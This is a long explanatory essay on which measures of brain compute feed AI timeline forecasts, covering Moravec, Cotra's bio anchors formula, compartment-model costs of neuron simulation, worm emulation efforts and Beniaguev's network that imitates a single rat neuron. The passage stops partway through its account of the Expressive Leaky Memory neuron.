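# Which measure of brain compute an AI timeline forecast needs, and what the complexity of single neurons changes

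## What a compute-based AI forecast calculates

A compute-based AI forecast estimates when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive by comparing the amount of arithmetic, or "compute", needed to create such a system with the amount a developer can afford in a given year. Forecasters can plot trends in what developers can afford, but the amount needed is much harder to estimate because they have to guess it before the system exists. Many of them have looked for clues in the human brain, which already does what they want the machine to do.

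Forecasters use the phrase "brain compute" for at least four quantities, though. Two of them are rates (arithmetic per second) and two are totals, and the totals alone differ by a factor of about 1e17. (In this notation the number after the "e" counts the zeros: 1e3 is a thousand, 1e9 a billion.)

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Most of the neuroscience in these forecasts comes from one survey, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for it.

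Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. An adult male brain holds about 86 billion of them, give or take 8 billion, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles (ions) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon.

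The axon ends in many terminals, each of which meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite, across a narrow gap. This junction is called a synapse. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, pushing its voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarize the size of that push as one number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is one of the main ways the brain learns.

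In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith gives the counts that most estimates start from. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, and each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Multiplying the two gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Many older estimates used a higher firing rate, commonly ten spikes per second and sometimes a hundred or more.

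How much arithmetic it takes to model one arriving spike is a separate question. The simplest model, the point neuron, adds up the weighted inputs and fires if the sum is large enough, which takes about one operation per arriving spike. Real dendrites are more than passive wires, and inputs can interact in them before reaching the cell body. How much this matters for a forecast depends on which of the four quantities it uses.

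### FLOP, and the gap between running and training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and did up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer cost roughly $1 billion and did about 4e17 FLOP/s.

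Carlsmith's estimates in FLOP/s describe an amount of compute that would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. They don't count the brain's own operations, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to matching a steel bridge with bricks. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals", but a builder can work out a number that would be enough to carry the same traffic, and that number doesn't have to be the smallest possible. Carlsmith also assumes that memory and the speed of moving data are not bottlenecks. In real machines they often are, so a figure such as 1e15 FLOP/s is not a full hardware specification.

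Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times more. Training takes so much because the system runs again and again on examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers. AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind built to play Go, played about 5 million games against itself during training. Developers only need to train a system once, and can then copy it as often as they like.

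### Moravec's date for a computer equal to one brain

Older forecasts did not count the compute needed for training. The best known is the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its patch of the image, and the retina refreshes the picture roughly ten times per second. A vision program uses about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 1e9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

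Moravec then needed to set a price, because a machine that does what a person does makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person. He assumed about $1,000 for the machine's "brain". By extrapolating the falling cost of computers, he estimated that this amount would buy the necessary computing power in the 2020s, and that home computers would have it before 2030.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up rather well. The V100 reached 1e14 FLOP/s years before his deadline, though at about ten times his price (an instruction is not quite a FLOP, so the match is loose). By his figure, the chip was fast enough to run the mind of a humanlike robot, but someone who bought one in 2020 did not have the software for such a mind.

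Moravec anticipated this objection and replied that computing power had always set the pace of AI. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked with machines that ran about a million instructions per second, and the field stalled. When the power available to them began to double every year, machines started to read text and recognise speech. His claim about what limits AI has held up well, but it doesn't justify his forecast date, because a machine can be fast enough to run a program long before anyone has the means to produce it.

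Moravec's paper also described factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's processor, that would do the learning and pass the results on to every robot. He called this "decoupling training from use". Yet the date he published is when the robot's processor would be cheap. A modern forecast would instead estimate when the factory could afford the learning.

### The forecast formula

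Ajeya Cotra asked that question in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which also published Carlsmith's survey. Her draft uses the compute a training run needs as a rough measure of how hard the software is to create, because training turns compute and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

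The forecast has two inputs. The first is the training compute required, which Cotra defined for the algorithms of 2020. A later Open Philanthropy report that extends her framework spells out the condition that experts in 2020 would have had two to five years to experiment with the larger budget and design the run. The second input is the effective compute a developer can afford each year, which is the product of the money spent on one run, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms since 2020. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute.

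If affordable effective compute grows at a steady rate, the date follows from one line:

$$T = T_0 + \frac{\log_{10}(C/E_0)}{g}$$

Here *C* is the training compute required, *E₀* is the effective compute affordable in the starting year *T₀*, and *g* is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The numerator is the gap between *C* and *E₀* in orders of magnitude, and dividing it by *g* gives the wait in years.

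According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a developer who is eight orders of magnitude short would wait about twenty years, and raising *C* by a factor of ten would add about two and a half years. An error in the growth rate *g* matters more because *g* divides the entire gap, so doubling *g* halves the wait.

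Unlike the formula, Cotra's model caps both the fall in prices and the growth in spending, so later tenfold increases in compute take longer. She also spread her probability for *C* over six hypotheses rather than using a single value. Most of the hypotheses were tied to a biological quantity (an "anchor"), and their central estimates ran from about 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. She reserved 10% in case all of them were too low. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She gave 2050 as her median.

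A reader who distrusts every comparison with the brain can still use the formula without the anchors, but must then find *C* another way. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological part with his own estimates of the compute required.

### Four quantities, three questions

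The brain figures that forecasters put into this machinery, or confuse with those that belong there, are these:

| Quantity | Unit | Typical figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation cost | FLOP/s (rate) | 1e18 to 1e25 | How fast must a computer be to simulate the brain's neurons in a chosen degree of biophysical detail? |
| Running cost (*F*) | FLOP/s (rate) | 1e15, plausibly 1e13 to 1e17 | How fast must a computer be to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain, by any method? |
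| Lifetime compute | FLOP (total) | 1e24 | How much compute does one brain get through between birth and adulthood? |
| Evolution compute | FLOP (total) | 1e41 | How much compute did all animal nervous systems get through on the way to humans? |

Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and put less than 10% on the tasks requiring more than 1e21. The emulation range, which Carlsmith took from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain simulation, reflects an informal poll at a workshop. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of guests shaped the answer. Cotra calculated lifetime compute by multiplying a brain's FLOP/s by about a billion seconds, and evolution compute by multiplying a guess at the combined FLOP/s of all ancestral animals by about a billion years.

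Both reports are old for this field. The publisher of Carlsmith's report now warns that some of its content may be outdated, and Cotra labelled hers a work in progress. Her forecast has held up less well than her brain figures. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), which reads out the blogger Scott Alexander's essays, called a date around the 2050s no longer plausible and said current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes much of the error to *g*, the yearly growth in effective compute. John Crox, who in 2025 checked a successor to Cotra's model against data from 2020 to 2025, found that both models had underestimated this growth. The brain figures may be out of date because Carlsmith's report covers neuroscience only up to 2020.

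The relevant row of the table depends on which event the forecaster wants to date. Forecasting when a developer can train an advanced system requires a total, *C*. Lifetime and evolution compute are direct guesses at *C*. Cotra put most of her weight on an indirect estimate, in which the rate of compute needed to run a neural network determines its size, and its size determines how much training it needs. Her forecast therefore has to convert a rate into a total, which requires further assumptions.

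For given hardware, the number of copies of the system that could then run depends only on *F*. Suppose a developer spends 1e30 FLOP on a training run that lasts 1e7 seconds, a little under four months. The hardware must do 1e23 FLOP/s. Provided memory keeps up, the same hardware could then run a hundred million copies if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, or a hundred if each needs 1e21. The training date is the same in both cases, but the effects on the world would differ.

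The compute needed to emulate a brain belongs in a separate forecast of when brains will be simulated, because a developer can train a capable AI system without simulating any neurons. Compute may not be what holds simulation back. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's survey, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

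## The cost of simulating neurons in biophysical detail

A biophysical simulation treats a neuron as an electrical circuit and calculates the voltage in each part of it thousands of times per simulated second. Emulation compute is the amount needed to run the simulation at the brain's own speed, and it depends on how much of the neuron's machinery the modeller includes.

### What a compartment model computes

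The method goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 published equations for the spike in the giant axon of a squid. They described the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and its ion channels as resistors whose resistance changes with the voltage. Sodium ions rush in through one kind of channel and push the voltage up, then potassium ions leave through another and bring it back down. For a patch of membrane at voltage *V*, the main equation is:

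$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L) + I$$

Here *C* is the membrane's capacitance and *I* is the current that enters the patch from elsewhere. The other three terms are the flows of sodium, potassium and a small constant leak. Each is a conductance *g* (how easily the ions pass when the channels are fully open) multiplied by the gap between the present voltage and the voltage *E* at which that flow would stop. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the gates in the channels have opened. Each has its own equation, for example:

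$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(V)\,(1-m) - \beta_m(V)\,m$$

The gates' opening rate α and closing rate β depend on the voltage. The gates control the current, and the current changes the voltage, so a computer has to work through the equations in small time steps. In 1952 people did this by hand, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the work for a single spike at eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

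One patch is enough for a cell whose voltage is the same everywhere. A neuron with long dendrites is different, because the voltage at the tip of a branch can be far from the voltage in the cell body. A compartment model deals with this by cutting the neuron into pieces so short that neighbours differ by only about 5%. Where a fibre runs on without branching, pieces of 100 to 200 micrometres will do, but a bushy dendrite needs pieces of 10 micrometres or less. Each piece has its own copy of the equations, and the program repeats the same cycle for all of them:

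1. Take the voltage in each compartment and compute how fast its gates open or close.
2. Update the gates and compute the ion currents.
3. Add the currents from synapses and from neighbouring compartments.
4. Advance the voltage by one time-step and start again.

Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the time-step must be about that short. One simulated second then takes about 10,000 rounds of the cycle.

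### From one neuron to a whole brain

In 2004 the computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to simulate eleven models of a neuron, and Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce his counts. Integrate-and-fire, a kind of point neuron, needs the fewest, at 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 5,000 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's own model needs 13,000 FLOP/s. He derived it from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by keeping the overall pattern of their behaviour and dropping the individual ion currents. The Hodgkin-Huxley model with a single compartment needs 1.2 million FLOP/s.

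The hundredfold saving from Izhikevich's simplified model may not hold when a simulation requires high accuracy or short time-steps. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites later work in which the model then needs hundreds or even thousands of FLOP per millisecond.

Multiplying these counts by 1e11 neurons (the number in a human brain, rounded up) gives the following totals. Like Izhikevich's counts, they leave out the arithmetic for synapses.

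| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5e3 | 5e14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6e6 | 6e17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 1.2e10 | 1.2e21 |
| The same with time-steps ten times shorter | 1.2e11 | 1.2e22 |

The number of compartments affects the compute estimate most and is the least settled input. Sandberg and Bostrom use 10,000 per neuron because they expect an accurate model to need about one per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five are enough in many situations, including some where the dendrites interact with the cell body. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain, including its synapses, takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, a range that covers point neurons and five-compartment neurons. At that rate, a human brain would need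 roughly 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, thousands of times less than with 10,000 compartments per neuron.

Some published totals contain errors. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.2e18 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each, a thousandth of the figure in the table above. They seem to have entered 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 per second. Their main table lists 1e22 FLOP/s for this kind of model, with ten variables per compartment instead of the four in Hodgkin and Huxley's model.

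A real machine also needs far more capacity than the neuron equations alone require. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, using a nominal 1.15e13 FLOP/s. One simulated second took 5,942 seconds. Running in real time would have required about 7e16 FLOP/s, or 3e9 per neuron, although six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments account for only 7e6. Most of the load came from the synapses, and processors rarely reach their nominal speed.

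### Levels of detail

Voltages and channels are only one possible stopping point. Neurons also contain thousands of kinds of protein and many smaller chemicals, and some of these change how the cell responds. Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the options as levels and estimated the cost of running a human brain at each:

| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | Time-steps per second | FLOP/s |
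|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 1e15 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Voltages and ion channels in compartments | 1e16 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Also small chemicals in each compartment (the metabolome) | 1e18 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Also proteins and gene expression | 1e19 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
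| Also where in the cell those complexes sit | 1e21 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Every single molecule | 1e25 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

(The factors they list for spiking neurons actually multiply to 1e19, so that row may be ten times too low.)

The compute required rises down the table because there are more things to track and because smaller things move faster, which calls for shorter time-steps. The last row requires thirteen orders of magnitude more than the row before it. Four come from the number of molecules and nine from the time-step, which shrinks to a millionth of a billionth of a second.

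Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain Project's biologically detailed simulations of brain tissue, has estimated that a molecular simulation of the brain would take 4e29 FLOP/s. That is close to the second-to-last row and more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the last one, so calling a simulation molecular hardly narrows down how much compute it needs.

The compute needed to emulate a brain therefore has no natural upper limit until someone chooses a level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that reproduces a system's internal causes and effects "at some suitable level of description", whereas a simulation matches only the outward results. Emulation requires a level below which the details stop mattering, a condition they call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so a program that imitates an old computer only has to reproduce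 its bits and can ignore the currents in its circuits. Scale separation fails in turbulent fluids because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulent fluids in this respect.

Nobody has shown what level of detail is enough to emulate a brain. In the 2007 workshop poll behind the range of 1e18 to 1e25, the apparent consensus was a level between spiking neurons and the metabolome, though two participants suspected that early emulations might need to model protein complexes. Randal Koene, who also took part, thought system identification would settle the question. This means working out the rules of an unknown system from how it behaves. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said that the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely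 with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron atom by atom, the level of detail at the bottom of the table, for a useful length of time. They report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and a few millionths on the best hardware, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

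### The largest simulations so far

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have existed for about twenty years. In 2005 Izhikevich ran one with 1e11 neurons and 1e15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors, and one simulated second took 50 days. He could not store that many connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. This worked only because the wiring was made up, so the method could not be used to copy a real brain. In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale model on 14,000 graphics chips. Zanichelli and colleagues class it as a feasibility test with simplified neurons.

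The most detailed recent run simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer, which has 158,976 nodes. A team led by the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented it at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model includes biophysical detail below the level of the single cell and shows the cortex at rest. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* puts its size at about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons. Yamazaki told GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, that the run was "only the first step" towards whole-brain and eventually human models.

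Memory and communication between chips limit these simulations more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with at most five compartments per neuron takes about 1e14 FLOP/s, which one modern graphics chip can supply. The simulation also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest chip they consider has 288 gigabytes. A group of chips has enough memory, but the chips must constantly exchange data, and the speed of the links between them has grown only 1.4-fold about every two years, while peak processing speed has tripled.

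Zanichelli and colleagues think simulating a human brain at the same level of detail would take a cluster about the size of xAI's Colossus. Its 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 1e20 FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. That speed is roughly a tenth of what a simulation with 10,000 compartments per neuron would need, and a hundred-thousandth of the metabolome figure.

### The worm that compute could not deliver

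The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether compute is what limits emulation, because it has 302 neurons, its wiring diagram is known, and a consumer computer can simulate its nervous system in detail. If compute were the only obstacle, someone should have a working emulation of the worm by now.

The volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* since 2011 and has produced a simulated body that crawls. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by representing 136 of the worm's neurons with compartments under 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel, and connecting them to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, but it doesn't yet do anything else.

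Zanichelli and colleagues trace the remaining gaps largely to limited measurements. Zhao's team checked its single-neuron models against electrical recordings for five neurons, and set the parameters of the others by grouping them with similar cells. It then used an optimisation program to choose synapse strengths so that the whole network matched recorded activity. Different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, so a good match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Researchers also have recordings for only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm borrows values from related channels in other animals.

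The wiring diagram is also not enough to predict how signals travel. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that could not be predicted from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside synapses. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals.

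An alternative to biophysical simulation is to train an ordinary neural network on recordings. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimate from scaling that predicting nine times as far ahead would take about 30 times as much data.

This makes a strong case that a lack of measurements is the present limit, at least for the worm. The worm is an odd animal to generalise from, because most of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. But measurements are even scarcer in larger brains. The biggest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) identifies experimental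 data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Hardware would become a second barrier to simulating a human brain if the simulation needed thousands of compartments per neuron or detailed chemistry.

### What a newly found mechanism does to the cost

Each type of ion channel in a biophysical model adds a current to every compartment where it occurs, usually with two gating variables. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations have three gating variables. A model with 14 channel types and two gates for each has 28, so it needs about nine times as much computation per compartment if the gates account for most of the arithmetic.

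A discovery about dendrites can raise the compute required much more. If researchers find that dendritic branches produce their own small spikes, a model needs more than one compartment to represent them. Going from one compartment to five multiplies the compute per neuron by five, and going to 10,000 multiplies it by 10,000. Chemistry that matters inside each compartment could add another factor of a thousand, as the metabolome row shows.

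Biologists have identified about 200 chemicals involved in changing the strength of synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that many of them may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs. If so, a modeller could replace them with a handful of variables. New discoveries automatically increase the compute a simulation needs only if the modeller has committed to including everything at a given level of detail.

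A forecast of brain emulation directly uses the computing power needed to simulate neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough for each level of detail, using a fast trend from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers. The dates were 2019 or 2042 for spiking neurons, 2033 or 2068 for compartments with ion channels, and 2044 or 2087 for the metabolome. On these trends, a tenfold increase in the computing power required delays the hardware by about four to six years. It would delay a working emulation by that much only if hardware were the last requirement to be met. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, by scientists at the Allen Institute, puts a human emulation a few decades away, and much of that time would go into measuring brains.

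A forecast of when a developer can train an advanced AI system does not use emulation cost. A new channel could still affect the forecast if it changes what the neuron sends to other neurons, because that might raise the running cost *F*.

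## The cost of reproducing one neuron's inputs and outputs

A neuron influences other neurons mostly through its spikes, so a program that replaces it mainly has to produce the right spikes at the right times. The program has to reproduce the neuron's input-output function, the rule that maps arriving spikes to outgoing ones, but it does not have to simulate the ion currents that carry out the rule in the cell. How much compute this saves depends on how small a program can reproduce the function. Since 2019, researchers have tried to find out by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell.

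### Training a network to imitate a rat neuron

The best-known attempt is the first chapter of David Beniaguev's doctoral thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). Beniaguev did the work with his supervisors, Idan Segev and Michael London. They released a preprint in 2019 and published the work in the journal *Neuron* in 2021.

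The team used an existing compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, rather than recording from a living cell. These cells are large, with one cluster of dendrites around the cell body and another at the end of a long trunk. The model has 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel. Each compartment received one excitatory input, which pushes the voltage up, and one inhibitory input, which pushes it down, so the cell had 1,278 inputs. Spikes arrived at random, at rates that the team kept changing. The highest rates were equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. Over more than 200 hours of simulated time, the cell fired about once per second on average.

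An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a non-linear function. Here the first layer's inputs showed which of the 1,278 lines had carried a spike in each recent millisecond. For the current millisecond, the last layer predicted the probability that the cell would fire and the voltage in its cell body. A training program adjusted the weights until these predictions matched the simulation.

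The network that worked had seven layers of 128 units (called channels in the paper) and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. The team scored its spike predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the network gave a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The network scored 0.9911 on data not used in training, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

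An AUC of 0.9911 is less impressive than it sounds, because there are 999 silent milliseconds for every spike. To turn probabilities into predicted spikes, the team chose a cut-off with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which is about two false alarms per second for a cell that fires once per second. Some of these must be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as a false alarm, and the predicted spikes closely matched the timing of the real ones.

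Beniaguev and his supervisors took an AUC of 0.9910 as good enough and trained 75 networks of different shapes on this cell. Only networks of five to eight layers reached this threshold. The best network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) reached 0.9769. The depth required depends on the threshold, but the ranking of simple and complex cells was the same at other thresholds.

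The method does not always produce a large network. A network trained on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses needed only one hidden unit to reach 0.997. The seven-layer network also coped with kinds of input absent from its training data, such as spikes concentrated on a few branches or arriving in synchronised waves. Deeper networks did better on this test than shallow ones.

### What NMDA receptors do

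Excitatory synapses in the cortex release a chemical called glutamate, which opens two main kinds of channel on the receiving dendrite. AMPA receptors let in a brief current whatever the voltage. In the simulated rat cell, this current fades with a time constant of 3 milliseconds. The current through NMDA receptors (named after a laboratory chemical that activates them) fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds and depends strongly on the voltage. At a resting neuron's voltage, magnesium ions plug most of the NMDA channels, and the plugs come loose as the voltage rises. Modellers usually write the unplugged share as

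$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + \kappa\,e^{-\gamma V}}$$

where *κ* depends on the magnesium concentration and *γ* was 0.08 per millivolt in the rat simulation. While most channels are still plugged, a rise of 10 millivolts multiplies *B* by about $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2.

The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses received in the previous few tens of milliseconds. If they were active, they have already raised the local voltage, so the new spike lets in more current. With enough active neighbours, the added current raises the voltage further, which lets in still more current. Neuroscientists call the result an NMDA spike. A point neuron cannot reproduce this because it gives each input a fixed weight, regardless of the other inputs.

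To test how much NMDA receptors mattered, Beniaguev's team removed their current from the simulation and raised the input rates so that the cell still fired about once per second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units, using only the previous 43 milliseconds of input, reached an AUC of 0.9913. The cell still had its full tree of dendrites, its other voltage-dependent channels and occasional calcium spikes in the distant branches, so these features alone did not require a deep network.

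The shape of the cell matters too. Placing synapses on only part of the tree made the cell easier to imitate. A network with just one hidden layer of four units could imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse neuron. Most of the difficulty seems to come from combining many such branches over time.

### From one cell to 2e21 FLOP/s

Carlsmith turned the seven-layer network into a figure for the whole brain. The endnotes in Open Philanthropy's edition of his report contain the working, which he says Beniaguev found "about right":

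| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,278 input lines × 35 ms × 128 units | 5.7 million multiply-adds per ms |
| Other six layers | 6 × 128 units × 35 ms × 128 units | 3.4 million multiply-adds per ms |
| Whole network | sum of the two, rounded up | 10 million multiply-adds per ms |
| One second | × 1,000 | 1e10 multiply-adds |
| One cell | × 2 (one multiplication, one addition) | 2e10 FLOP/s |
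| Whole brain | × 1e11 neurons | 2e21 FLOP/s |

This is twice 1e21 FLOP/s, and he thought there was less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks required even that much. He called the result interesting evidence for very high estimates but gave it little weight on its own.

The last step in the table is the easiest to correct, because most of the brain's neurons are very different from layer 5 pyramidal cells. According to a 2009 count by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. Nearly all the cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four excitatory inputs each. A network with 1,278 input lines is far larger than such a cell needs. If simulating a granule cell takes as much compute as a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron (1.2e6 FLOP/s), which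 is a generous estimate, all of them together need about 8e16 FLOP/s.

For the cortex alone, the calculation gives

$$1.6\times10^{10}\ \text{neurons} \times 2\times10^{10}\ \text{FLOP/s} \approx 3\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

or about a sixth of the original total. This is still too generous to the network, because it treats every cortical neuron as a large layer 5 cell. Many pyramidal cells are smaller, and roughly a fifth of cortical neurons are not pyramidal cells at all. The cerebellum does have some very elaborate neurons, the Purkinje cells, but there are only some tens of millions of them. Even at a hundred times the cost of the rat cell, 20 million Purkinje cells would need 4e19 FLOP/s, which would add little to the cortical figure.

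### Why 2e10 FLOP/s is an upper bound

A network that imitates a cell is large enough for the task, but a smaller one might have worked too. Beniaguev and his supervisors therefore call their result an upper bound, noting that their training could have missed a smaller solution and that they tried only two families of network. They argue that the bound might still be fairly tight, because their method found a tiny network that imitates the integrate-and-fire neuron.

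Carlsmith's assumption that each layer reads 35 milliseconds of the layer below is doubtful, because seven such layers would look back 239 milliseconds and the network looked back 153. According to Beniaguev, the way the team divided this window among the layers made little difference to accuracy, and the team gave the first layer a longer stretch mainly to make its weights easier to display. The first layer needs the most computation because it has ten times as many inputs as the others. Dividing the window evenly, at about 23 milliseconds per layer, would reduce the network's computation from 9 million multiply-adds per millisecond to about 6 million.

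Most of the first layer's work is also multiplication by zero. Even at the heaviest traffic, about 16 spikes arrive per millisecond across 1,278 lines, so nearly 99% of the entries that the layer reads are zeros. A program that skips them could compute the layer with about 72,000 additions instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds. The other six layers, at Carlsmith's widths, then account for almost the entire cost, and the total falls to about 7e9 FLOP/s. (Graphics chips are often bad at skipping zeros, so the saving on real hardware could be smaller.)

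The zeros also hide the effect of the NMDA receptors. By Carlsmith's method, the one-layer network that imitates the cell without these receptors needs 1,278 × 43 × 128, or about 7 million, multiply-adds per millisecond. That is three quarters of the seven-layer figure, even though the cell is much simpler without the receptors. The number of layers a network needs measures how complicated the input-output function is, and it can change a great deal while the FLOP count changes little.

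By a rough count, the network performs several times more arithmetic than the simulation it imitates. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1.2e6 FLOP/s, so 639 of them take about 8e8 FLOP/s. The rat model has 12 types of channel instead of three, which might raise the total to a few billion FLOP/s.

That seems to contradict the paper, which reports that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical model. But the speed-up is in running time, and the team, which did not compare the two methods systematically, attributes part of it to graphics chips and the software written for them. Endnotes published by Open Philanthropy use the speed-up to estimate the FLOP/s that the biophysical model needs, multiplying the network's FLOP/s by about 1,000. Carlsmith calls this estimate very loose. Running times on different hardware and software are a poor guide to relative FLOP, and the direct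 count suggests that the estimate is thousands of times too high.

### Smaller models of the same cell

The team released its simulated inputs and outputs so that others could look for smaller models. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the seven-layer network was large because it keeps no running memory. It has to work out the cell's present state from a long stretch of past input, while a real neuron carries that state in its voltages and chemical concentrations.

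Their model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, has a small set of memory units that fade at different rates. It goes through the same steps each millisecond:

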